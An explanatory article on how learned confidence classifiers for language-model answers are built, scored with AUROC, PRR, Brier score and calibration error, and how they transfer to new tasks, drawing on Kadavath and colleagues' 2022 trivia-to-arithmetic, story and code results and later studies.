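# How learned confidence classifiers generalise to new tasks and harder questions

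## What a confidence classifier is

A confidence classifier is a predictor trained to estimate whether a language model's answer to a question is, or will be, correct. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a confidence score for each answer is useful to anyone who relies on it. To build the classifier, researchers have the model answer questions whose answers they know, mark each response as correct or incorrect, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its input is usually a hidden state, the vector of numbers that the language model computes at a given layer for a given token.

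A confidence classifier is trained on questions with known answers, but its estimates are most useful where nobody has marked the model's answers, either because marking takes too much work or because nobody can do it. Campos, Klassert and Ulges give an example of the first case in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026). Testing a program requires a working environment and a test suite, and a score that is quick to compute could help decide which programs to test. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues considered the second case. They were interested in how honesty, which for them includes a model's assessment of its own knowledge, generalises from easy questions to hard ones, partly because they worried about AI systems that have some insight people lack. In both cases, people train the classifier on one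 set of questions and use it on another, so its value depends on how much of its accuracy carries over.

### From marked answers to a score

The simplest confidence classifier is a linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged.

Building a confidence classifier requires a set of questions of which the model gets a fair number right and a fair number wrong, since the classifier has to learn to separate the two. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses question sets on which its models scored in the middle range. It also avoids multiple choice, where a lucky guess is marked the same as a known answer.

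The model then answers each question. The researcher can take a single answer at temperature zero, which means always picking the most probable next token, and record 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues instead drew 30 answers per question with some randomness. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question entered the training data 30 times, 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". If p is the classifier's predicted probability of "I know", the standard training penalty for that question adds up to −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 2/3, so the duplicates have the same effect as a fractional label. However, the fraction can be high even when few people would say the model knows the answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model that responds to "name a composite integer between 1 and 100" by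 picking integers at random will be right about three times in four.

A confidence classifier learns to predict whether a particular marking method will accept an answer. For trivia, a program can compare the answer with a list of accepted strings, and for code, it can run the tests. Longer answers need a looser method. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual options: ROUGE, which counts overlapping words; AlignScore, a trained model that estimates factual consistency with a reference answer; and a second language model acting as judge. If the method rejects a correct answer because of its unusual wording, that answer is labelled incorrect in the training data.

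Next the researcher runs the text through the model again, or reuses the earlier run, and stores the hidden state h at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed everything before it. Some researchers average over tokens instead. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean over all tokens of the answer by default. The best layer isn't known in advance, so researchers commonly fit a probe at many layers and keep the one that does best on held-out questions.

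What remains is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, the product w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and the sigmoid maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. (*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives the same formula for a probe that scores each option of a multiple-choice question.) For each example with label y, training adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w. A wrong answer that scored 0.9 therefore moves w away from its hidden state much more than one that scored 0.1. The trained w defines a single direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends only on how far h lies along that direction.

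Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use an even simpler method, with no iterative fitting. They average the model's hidden states over the questions it got right, do the same for the questions it got wrong, and use the difference between the two averages as w. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state along w, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. This score ranks questions, but converting it to a probability takes a further step.

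### How much of the model to train

When the model is frozen, the classifier can use only information that h already contains in a form a small predictor can read. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) compares a probe on a frozen model with a version that adds low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices inserted into the model. The probe is a small nonlinear neural network on the last layer. Training the adapters can change the hidden states so that correctness is easier to predict from them. A penalty keeps the adapted model's predictions close to those of the original.

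Kadavath and colleagues went further by training the whole network along with a value head, an extra output that produces one number instead of probabilities for the next token. This lets the classifier fit far more patterns, including quirks of the training questions. It also makes the network that produces the score somewhat different from the one whose answers the researchers marked.

The model can also output its score as text. Kadavath and colleagues tried training the model to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a figure such as 0%, 10% or 20%, but dropped the idea after early experiments in favour of the value head. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) trained a model to add a line such as "Confidence: 59%" after each answer to an arithmetic question. In one variant, the confidence levels were arbitrary first names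 (john, sam, matt), so the labels themselves didn't indicate which level was higher. Kapoor and colleagues use a method halfway between text and a value head. The adapted model chooses between two tokens that stand for "no" and "yes", and the probability of "yes" is the score.

### What the score is a score of

Two classifiers built by the same recipe can predict quite different things, depending on where the researcher reads h and what y records.

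If h comes from the last token of the question, before the model has generated anything, then y records whether the answer that follows will be correct. Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(IK), for "probability that I know". The probes in *No Answer Needed* and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) both work this way. In the latter, y records whether the model's first attempt at a program passes its unit tests. Because the score is available before the model answers, it can be used to decide whether to give the model the question at all. However, the classifier might succeed without detecting anything specific to the model, by picking up which questions are hard for everyone, as Kadavath and colleagues concede, or which prompts are long. To control for length, the code paper removes from every coordinate of h whatever prompt length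 linearly explains. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues train comparison classifiers on an unrelated model's numerical summary of the question's text. If those did equally well, the hidden state would add no information about the model that has to answer.

When h is read after a proposed answer, the target y becomes whether that answer is correct. Two answers to the same question can then get different scores, whereas P(IK) gives only one score per question. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own output where possible. Each question therefore appears once with each label, so recognising hard questions does not help the classifier predict the label. This design also fixes the share of correct answers at one half, which may differ from the share in actual use.

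Campos and colleagues separate out a target that the other two tend to hide. They show a model a program that it wrote earlier and ask whether the program is correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No". They call this output the model's verdict, and the verdict can itself be right or wrong:

| Tests | Verdict | Is the program correct? | Is the verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| pass | No | 1 | 0 |
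| fail | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| fail | No | 0 | 1 |

The two labels are the same when the verdict is "Yes" and opposite when it is "No", so someone who trains a classifier on one label and reads its scores as the other will go wrong on every program that the model rejects. A low score for the program is a reason to test it or throw it away, while a low score for the verdict is a reason to distrust the judge and use a better check, such as running the tests or asking a stronger model.

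### Output confidence, the baseline without labels

This labelling needs some justification, because a language model already produces probabilities. Output confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and it requires no computation beyond the run that produced the answer. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen letter.

Token probabilities are harder to use as a measure of confidence when the answer is free text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with length. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. Stacey and colleagues use this probability as their baseline, under the name maximum sequence probability. Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens deals with length, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the model still has to spread its probability over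 every way of phrasing the same fact. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" share that probability, so either may look doubtful even when the model puts almost no weight on any other person.

One way around this is to turn the answer into a yes-or-no question. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and measure the probability of "true", which they call P(True). Campos and colleagues do the same with code. They use the probability of "Yes" as the baseline for whether a program is correct, and the probability of the verdict the model gave as the baseline for whether that verdict is correct. A user can also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which requires no training. *No Answer Needed* includes this method as a baseline.

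Output confidence is the natural baseline for measuring transfer because it was not fitted to a set of labelled questions, so it cannot have picked up that set's peculiarities. It can still be wrong. A model may put 0.95 on a common misconception, and may do so more often in some subjects than in others. A trained classifier may easily beat output confidence on familiar questions, but the labels were worth collecting only if it also does so on the questions where people intend to use it.

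### How the new questions can differ

Researchers call a test in distribution if its data resemble the training data, and out of distribution if they differ in subject, format, difficulty or some other respect. In practice they grade the difference by where the data come from. Stacey and colleagues, for instance, go from the same dataset to other datasets that include the same task, and then to a single dataset from a different task. This grading is sensible, but it doesn't show what will fail. To work that out, it helps to ask which part of the joint distribution of h and y has changed.

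In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links them to the labels stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where a cat is still labelled a cat. For a probe, covariate shift means hidden states in regions where the training set had few or no examples. If some coordinate of h hardly varied across the training questions, the marks carried almost no information about its weight in w. When that coordinate varies widely in a test set, it will move the score by an amount that the training data barely constrained.

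The base rate, the share of answers that are correct, may change on its own. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates this with disease: infected people look the same from one population to the next, but there may be many more of them in one than in the other. The effect on a classifier follows from Bayes' rule. If the base rate was π in training and is π′ in use, the correct odds for an answer are

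new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

If a classifier is trained on an even mix of correct and incorrect answers but used where only 20% are correct, its scores need correcting. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The correction multiplies these odds by 0.25, giving 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5. In a linear probe, this amounts to changing the constant b. The correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so an uncorrected probe still ranks them as well as before, as measured by AUROC, but its probabilities are all miscalibrated. The correction is easy if π′ is known, but *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which studies probes that estimate whether a video model has seen enough footage to answer, notes that the person deploying the probe may not know it.

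The relation between inputs and labels may also change, which is called concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* gives the example of classifying newspaper articles as local or world news, where the same article takes a different label if the newspaper is in another city. Changing the marking rule causes concept shift for a confidence classifier, since an answer that a lenient judge accepted may fail under exact string comparison.

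If the marking rule is fixed, no individual question changes its label, because the language model is the same network and at temperature zero gives the same answer to the same question. But the one direction that the probe reads can mean different things on different tasks. On trivia, a large value of w·h might go along with the model having seen the fact many times. On multi-step calculation, it might reflect a familiar-looking problem statement and have little to do with whether the arithmetic is right. Adjusting b cannot fix this. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learned predictor, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. It argues that coping with concept shift takes further learning, possibly from new labelled examples, which are missing where people most want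 a confidence score.

Real changes of task usually involve more than one of these forms. Suppose a team trains a probe on school arithmetic and then applies it to competition problems. The new problems are longer and use notation absent from the training set. The model's success rate might fall from 90% to 20%. Something like familiarity in the hidden state could accompany correct answers on the easy set but tempting wrong ones on the hard set. A move from film trivia to chemistry, at roughly equal difficulty, can produce the same mixture. A drop in the probe's performance does not by itself show which change caused it, and finding out generally takes some marked answers from the new task.

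## Measuring ranking and calibration

A confidence score can rank answers by how likely they are to be right, and it can estimate the probability that each one is right. A classifier may do one of these well and the other badly, so whether it appears to transfer to a new task can depend on which measure the researcher reports.

### Ranking

AUROC measures the ordering. Take every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and count the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. Ties count half:

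AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of a randomly drawn correct answer and s⁻ is the score of a randomly drawn wrong one. Suppose a classifier gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the exception is the pair with the correct answer at 0.4 and the wrong one at 0.6. AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

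The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from another way to compute the same number. An overseer could accept every answer whose confidence score is above some threshold. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold falls, and AUROC is the area under it. It therefore summarises all thresholds, including many that no overseer would choose. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that about 60% used AUROC.

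Stacey and colleagues instead use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is closer to what an overseer does with the scores. Sort the answers by score, discard them one at a time from the bottom, and after each step record the average correctness of those that remain. The area under this curve then goes on a scale set by two reference curves:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_best − A_random)

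A_random is the area when answers are discarded at random, and A_best is the area when all the worst answers are discarded first. In the example, average correctness starts at 0.50, then becomes 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as answers are discarded. The mean of these six values is 0.753. The best possible order would give 0.808 and random discarding 0.50, so PRR is (0.753 − 0.50)/(0.808 − 0.50), or 0.82. A PRR of 1 is the best possible ordering, 0 is chance (compared with 0.5 for AUROC), and a value below 0 is worse than discarding at random. PRR also works when correctness is a grade between 0 and 1, whereas AUROC requires a cut-off to convert each grade to correct or incorrect.

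### Calibration

Now halve every score. The correct answers get 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the wrong ones 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The order is the same, so AUROC and PRR don't move. As probabilities the new scores are much worse: half of the answers are correct, but the average score has fallen from 0.52 to 0.26. The Brier score reflects this:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the score of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Halving the scores raises it from 0.158 to 0.248. A constant score of 0.5 gets 0.25, so by this measure the halved classifier is hardly better than no classifier, although it still ranks eight of nine pairs correctly.

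The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. If answers with the same score s are grouped together, and f is the share of correct answers in each group, the Brier score equals the average of (s − f)² plus the average of f(1 − f), taken over all answers. The first term measures miscalibration, and the second shrinks as the groups become mostly right or mostly wrong. When the Brier score gets worse on a new task, it doesn't show which term changed. Comparing Brier scores between tasks with different base rates is also risky. If only 5% of answers are correct, giving every answer a score of 0.05 produces a low Brier score of 0.0475, even though it doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

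Expected calibration error (ECE) covers the calibration part alone. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score and compares each bin's mean score (conf) with its share of correct answers (acc):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equally many predictions in each. They also report a root-mean-square version, which averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, so that large gaps weigh more. In the six-answer example with two bins, the upper three answers have a mean score of 0.73 and are 67% correct, and the lower three have a mean score of 0.30 and are 33% correct, for an ECE of 0.05. After halving, it is 0.24.

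ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. For the original six scores, it is 0.02 with one bin and 0.35 with six. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out inside a wide bin, while a narrow bin has so few answers that chance produces a gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Scores | AUROC | PRR | Brier score | ECE (two bins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.158 | 0.05 |
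| halved | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.248 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the most obvious gap in ECE. A classifier that gives every answer the overall base rate has no calibration error, but its scores can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Calibrated scores need not be coherent

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) begin their case against using calibration as the main criterion for confidence scores with this constant classifier. They add that calibration depends on both the score and the set of questions. If a set has equal numbers of history and law questions, and a model gets 90% of the history questions and 10% of the law questions right, a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on the whole set but off by 0.4 on each half.

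They mainly argue that calibration doesn't ensure that scores for different questions are consistent with each other, as probabilities must be. For example, to say where a certain film's director was born, a model has to identify the director and then give the birthplace. If the prompt names the director, only the second step remains, and it can't be harder than the full question. To be coherent, the model's confidence in the full question therefore can't exceed its confidence in the second step.

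Matta and colleagues checked this on MuSiQue, a set of questions built from such steps. They drew 16 answers per question from a Qwen reasoning model, grouped the answers by meaning, and used each group's share of the answers as the model's confidence in that answer. On 31% of the questions, confidence was higher for the full question than for the easier remainder. When the model stated its confidence as a number, this happened on only 4.9% of questions, but nearly all the stated values were close to 1, which leaves little room for one to exceed another.

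The 31% probably includes some noise, since two shares estimated from 16 answers each can come out in the wrong order when the underlying probabilities are close. On smaller samples from other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of seven to nine percentage points. The sampling-based scores also had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.251 on a separate set of factual questions, so the experiment found incoherence alongside mediocre calibration. The claim that good calibration wouldn't remove the incoherence therefore rests more on logic than on these results.

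Matta and colleagues did not test trained probes, but the usual training loss for a probe treats each answer separately and doesn't require the score for a question to be consistent with the scores for its parts. Someone who multiplies the scores of ten steps to estimate whether a whole piece of work is right assumes this consistency, which good calibration on single answers doesn't provide.

### Easy and hard problems in one test set

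Ranking measures also have a weakness that directly affects claims about hard questions. Suppose a model solves problem A 90% of the time and problem B 10% of the time, and a researcher collects 100 answers to each. A classifier gives 0.9 to every answer to A and 0.1 to every answer to B, regardless of the answer's content.

There are 100 correct answers (90 to A, 10 to B) and 100 wrong ones (10 to A, 90 to B), which makes 10,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The classifier ranks 8,100 pairs correctly, because the correct answer is to A and the wrong one is to B. It ranks 100 pairs incorrectly, because the correct answer is to B and the wrong one is to A. In the other 1,800 pairs, both answers are to the same problem, so they are ties and count half. The pooled AUROC, calculated over the whole set, is therefore (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90, but the AUROC within either problem is 0.50.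 The classifier is perfectly calibrated, yet it cannot tell a right answer to problem A from a wrong one. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with ten answers to each of two questions.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general relation:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. In the example λ is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), on forecasting whether an AI agent will fail at a task, reports a test in which more than 99.93% of the comparisons were between different combinations of model and task. Difficulty alone can then produce an impressive figure: a predictor that used only the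 difficulty of the task, and nothing from the run itself, had a pooled AUROC of 0.9454 in one of the paper's tests and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Many studies collect only one answer per problem. In that case λ is zero, and the AUROC contains no comparison between two answers to the same problem.

Bulut also re-examined an earlier report that a probe on a reasoning model's hidden state after only four tokens of output could predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84. He rebuilt the setup with 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 public answers, and got a similar 0.849 when pooling across problems. When he tested the same probe within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, its AUROC fell to 0.496. A second probe, trained on differences between attempts at the same problem, did only slightly better, reaching 0.556 at its best position. Most of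 the signal came from three problems on which failures were rare. Bulut doesn't claim that hidden states never contain information about the individual attempt, and later positions or larger models may give a different result.

Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in output confidence. They summarised token probabilities in four ways on five models. In all 20 combinations, the score separated questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

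How much this matters depends on the use. P(IK) gives one score per question, so its within-problem AUROC is 0.5 by construction, which is not a defect. An overseer deciding which questions to pass to a stronger model needs to know their difficulty, but only within-problem AUROC matters for picking the best of several candidate answers. Campos and colleagues recommend reporting both overall and within-problem AUROC, and they find a large gap between the two for code.

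Even for sorting questions, though, a classifier that scores high on a mixed set may score lower on uniformly hard questions. Suppose A and B are replaced with two hard problems that the model solves 15% and 5% of the time. A classifier that gives exactly these rates as its scores has perfect information about difficulty, yet its pooled AUROC is 0.64. The classifier is no worse than before, but the problems are closer in difficulty, so knowing which one an answer belongs to helps less. A fall from 0.90 on a mixed set to 0.64 on a hard one might therefore be due entirely to the narrower range of difficulty. A researcher can check this by scoring a question-only baseline on both sets, as Bulut advises, and seeing how far its AUROC falls.

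Pooling can also make the worse method look better. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses a benchmark whose parts differ in difficulty, with accuracy from about 0.4 to over 0.8. It reports its main results separately for each part, because a pooled AUROC can rank two methods in the opposite order from every individual part. This effect is related to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

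A probe's AUROC does not always drop on harder questions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) splits the MATH set of competition problems by its five official difficulty levels and tests a probe for three models. The probe's AUROC stayed nearly flat across these groups, while the share of wrong answers ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%. However, the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for the separate levels, and each level still mixes easier and harder problems.

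### The marking rule

All of these measures assume that the correctness labels are right. According to Ilia and Aziz, 91% of the papers they surveyed used a program or a model to mark answers, and only 14 of those 61 papers checked the marks against human judgement. Exact match and word overlap can reject a correct answer because of its wording. A language model judge handles paraphrase better, but it may have its own biases, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that the judge's marks can also vary with the prompt's wording, with the choice of model and between runs.

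If marking errors have nothing to do with the confidence score, their effect is easy to work out. Let α be the share of answers marked correct that are really wrong, and β the share marked wrong that are really correct. Then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With α and β both at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82, and one of 0.60 is measured as 0.58. The better classifier's AUROC drops four times as much, so good and bad methods look more alike than they are.

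Real marking errors can distort results more than this, because they often correlate with the confidence score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) examines one cause of this correlation, response length. A long correct answer tends to get a low sequence probability, and it may also be marked wrong because it has too little word overlap with a short reference answer. The low score then matches the incorrect mark, which makes sequence probability look more accurate than it is.

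Ilia and Aziz tested how far this can distort a comparison by having people mark four models' answers to 300 questions, then ranking seven confidence measures by AUROC under human and automatic marks. None of the seven was a probe on hidden states, but the same problem would apply to one. Automatic marking lowered the ranks of the best measures most. For one Qwen model on trivia, the measure that was best under human marks fell to an average rank of 6.3 out of seven under the poorest marking rules, while the worst rose to 1.3. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* shows that the choice of rule can favour a particular method by deliberately picking rules that lift individual methods into the top three.

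Conclusions about transfer move with the rule as well. Stacey and colleagues scored one kind of probe under four rules on question sets with short answers, first after training on similar data and then after training on several datasets from a different task:

| Marking rule | PRR, similar training data | PRR, different task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.35 | 56% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.70 | 0.33 | 47% |
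| Exact match | 0.70 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Language model as judge | 0.68 | 0.48 | 71% |

On familiar data, the grading rules agree to within 0.07. When the task changes, the measured loss in the probe's value is more than half with exact match but under a third with a language model as judge.

### The size of the test set

An AUROC from a few hundred answers is a rough estimate. Bulut's pooled AUROC of 0.849 came from 1,024 answers to only 128 problems, and its interval runs from 0.735 to 0.919. For comparison, he scored a measure of difficulty, the success rate of other attempts at the same problem, on 192,315 answers to 91,573 problems. That measure's AUROC was 0.873, with an interval from 0.870 to 0.876.

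The number of problems matters as well as the number of answers, because answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Researchers therefore compute the interval with a clustered bootstrap. They draw whole problems at random from the test set, with replacement, recompute AUROC, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies. To compare two classifiers, Campos and colleagues score both on each of 2,000 such draws and take the difference, so that a draw of unusually easy problems affects both alike. Even then, a small test set can leave the comparison inconclusive. In a test on 17 held-out problems, Bulut found that early internal signals added 0.026 to the AUROC of a question-only baseline, with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167, which is consistent with either no gain or a large one.

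Hard questions make this worse because AUROC compares correct answers with wrong ones, and few answers are correct. If a model gets 10 of 200 hard questions (5%) right, moving one of those ten answers from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by about 0.1. That is as large as many of the differences between methods that researchers want to measure.

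## The first transfer test, from trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

Research on how well confidence classifiers carry over to unfamiliar tasks began largely with a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained classifiers on trivia questions to predict P(IK), the chance that a model will answer correctly, and tested them on arithmetic, stories, code and mathematical word problems.

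Two earlier studies tried smaller changes of task. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, started with a model that finds answers in short passages and trained a second, much simpler classifier to predict its errors. The classifier's inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest answer probabilities. They tested the system on an equal mix of questions from familiar and unfamiliar sets, and allowed it to decline to answer. Using only the model's output confidence, the system could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar questions raised this to 54%, and one also trained on an unfamiliar set not used in the test raised it to 56%. In all the question sets, the answer was still somewhere in a passage.

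*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, from May 2022, tested transfer only within arithmetic. It trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, the two scored about the same, at 0.155 for the stated confidence and 0.153 for the constant.

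### Training on trivia

Kadavath and colleagues used four language models of the same design, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models were pretrained to continue text and had no further training as assistants.

The trivia dataset, TriviaQA, was large enough to train on. Each prompt began with ten other trivia questions and their answers, so that the model would answer in a format that could be marked by string comparison. The researchers sampled the 30 answers per question at temperature 1, where the model picks each token according to its computed probabilities. Training updated the whole network along with the value head that outputs the score. Together, the 30 marked copies of a question act as a fractional label, but their individual labels often conflict. This made the training signal noisy and required an unusually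 large batch of 7,680 examples per update.

The test counted a question as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers to it were right. This differs slightly from the training target, which was the model's success rate, so even perfect estimates of that rate would get a Brier score above zero. For example, if the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the correct estimate is 0.6 but the test label is 1. The squared error for that question, which is averaged into the Brier score, is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

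There were four other tasks:

- Mixed arithmetic, a computer-generated set that runs from 4 + 9 to 622 × 363 − 596.
- LAMBADA, a set of story passages in which the model has to supply a missing word at the end.
- Python function synthesis, in which the model completes a function from a real GitHub project and has to pass the project's own tests. The full set had 8,000 functions, 2,000 of them for testing.
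- GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, for which the model wrote out its reasoning before the final number.

Kadavath and colleagues compared a classifier trained only on TriviaQA with one trained on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. Neither trained on GSM8K. The results for the 52-billion-parameter model were:

| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on all tasks except GSM8K | Brier, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier, trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
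|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

### How much carried over

The classifier trained only on trivia ranked questions better than chance on every new task. The second classifier had also trained on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python, so its AUROC on those tasks roughly indicates what was achievable. The trivia classifier's improvement over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) was 88% as large as the second classifier's on arithmetic, 49% on Python and 30% on LAMBADA.

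The trivia classifier ranked arithmetic problems (0.928) better than trivia questions (0.864), probably because of the range of difficulty. An arithmetic set that mixes one-digit sums with three-digit products is easy to sort, and a classifier could do well by giving lower scores to problems with longer numbers. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* tested simple rules of this kind, including the size of the integers, and found that they couldn't account for GPT-3's stated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models and found a small signal in P(IK) specific to each, which suggests that P(IK) measures more than general difficulty.

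Calibration transferred much less well. The trivia classifier had a better AUROC on arithmetic than on trivia, but a worse Brier score (0.194 against 0.151). Its scores ranked the arithmetic problems nearly correctly but were inaccurate as probabilities. Rescaling the scores could fix much of that, but finding the right scale would require marking some arithmetic answers.

The classifier failed differently on LAMBADA, where its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Kadavath and colleagues explain that it gave low scores to nearly every passage, including those that the model completed correctly. For example, if the model knew the missing word in 65% of passages and the classifier gave every passage a score of 0.2, the Brier score would be 0.65 × 0.8² + 0.35 × 0.2² = 0.43. Rescaling would correct the overly low scores but leave the AUROC at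 0.606, so the scores would still be a poor guide to which completions to trust. Training on LAMBADA itself fixed both problems, which suggests that the model's hidden states could support a good score but that trivia questions had not taught the classifier how to compute it.

The Brier score for Python, 0.164, looks almost as good as the one for trivia, but the AUROC was only 0.687. A low base rate could explain this. If 21% of the functions counted as known, predicting 0.21 for every function would give a Brier score of about 0.166.

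The table also doesn't include a score that needs no labels, so it can't show whether the trivia classifier was worth training for use on the other tasks. In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues tried two such scores: the probability of the model's most likely answer, averaged over its tokens, and the entropy of 200 sampled answers, which is high when the answers vary a lot. Both partly separated known from unknown questions. On a set of programming problems, though, entropy became less useful as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct.

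### The word problems

GSM8K, a set of word problems, is the only task in the table that neither classifier was trained on. AUROC on it rose from 0.624 to 0.752 when the training data became more varied, so the gain must come from the added tasks. This is probably the most useful result in the study for anyone who wants a classifier to work on tasks without marked answers. It doesn't show whether the gain came from variety in general or from the arithmetic set, which may have helped because word problems also require arithmetic.

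The 52-billion-parameter model rarely got a GSM8K word problem right more than half the time, so few problems counted as known. Kadavath and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 for some of their charts. Those charts can't be compared directly with the table, because a problem that the model solved in 9 of 30 attempts is known in the charts but unknown in the table. Kadavath and colleagues also call the Brier scores for GSM8K somewhat misleading, since the many problems that the model got wrong and that received low scores dominate the average. If a tenth of the problems counted as known, a constant score of 0.1 would get a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than either classifier.

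Wider training also changed the direction of the calibration errors. The classifier trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on GSM8K, while training on all four tasks improved its calibration overall but made it overconfident. Someone who uses the score to decide which answers to accept may prefer the underconfident classifier, because overconfidence leads them to accept more wrong answers.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on three recent open models, using linear probes on frozen hidden states and 100 sampled answers per question. These models solve 93% to 96% of GSM8K. The Brier score in this study is the squared gap between the classifier's score and the fraction of sampled answers that were right, so the figures aren't comparable with those from 2022. They do allow a comparison with a constant score equal to the model's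 success rate on GSM8K, whose Brier score follows from the figures that Yang and colleagues report for random guessing:

| Model | Constant score | Probe trained on TriviaQA | Probe trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.041 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

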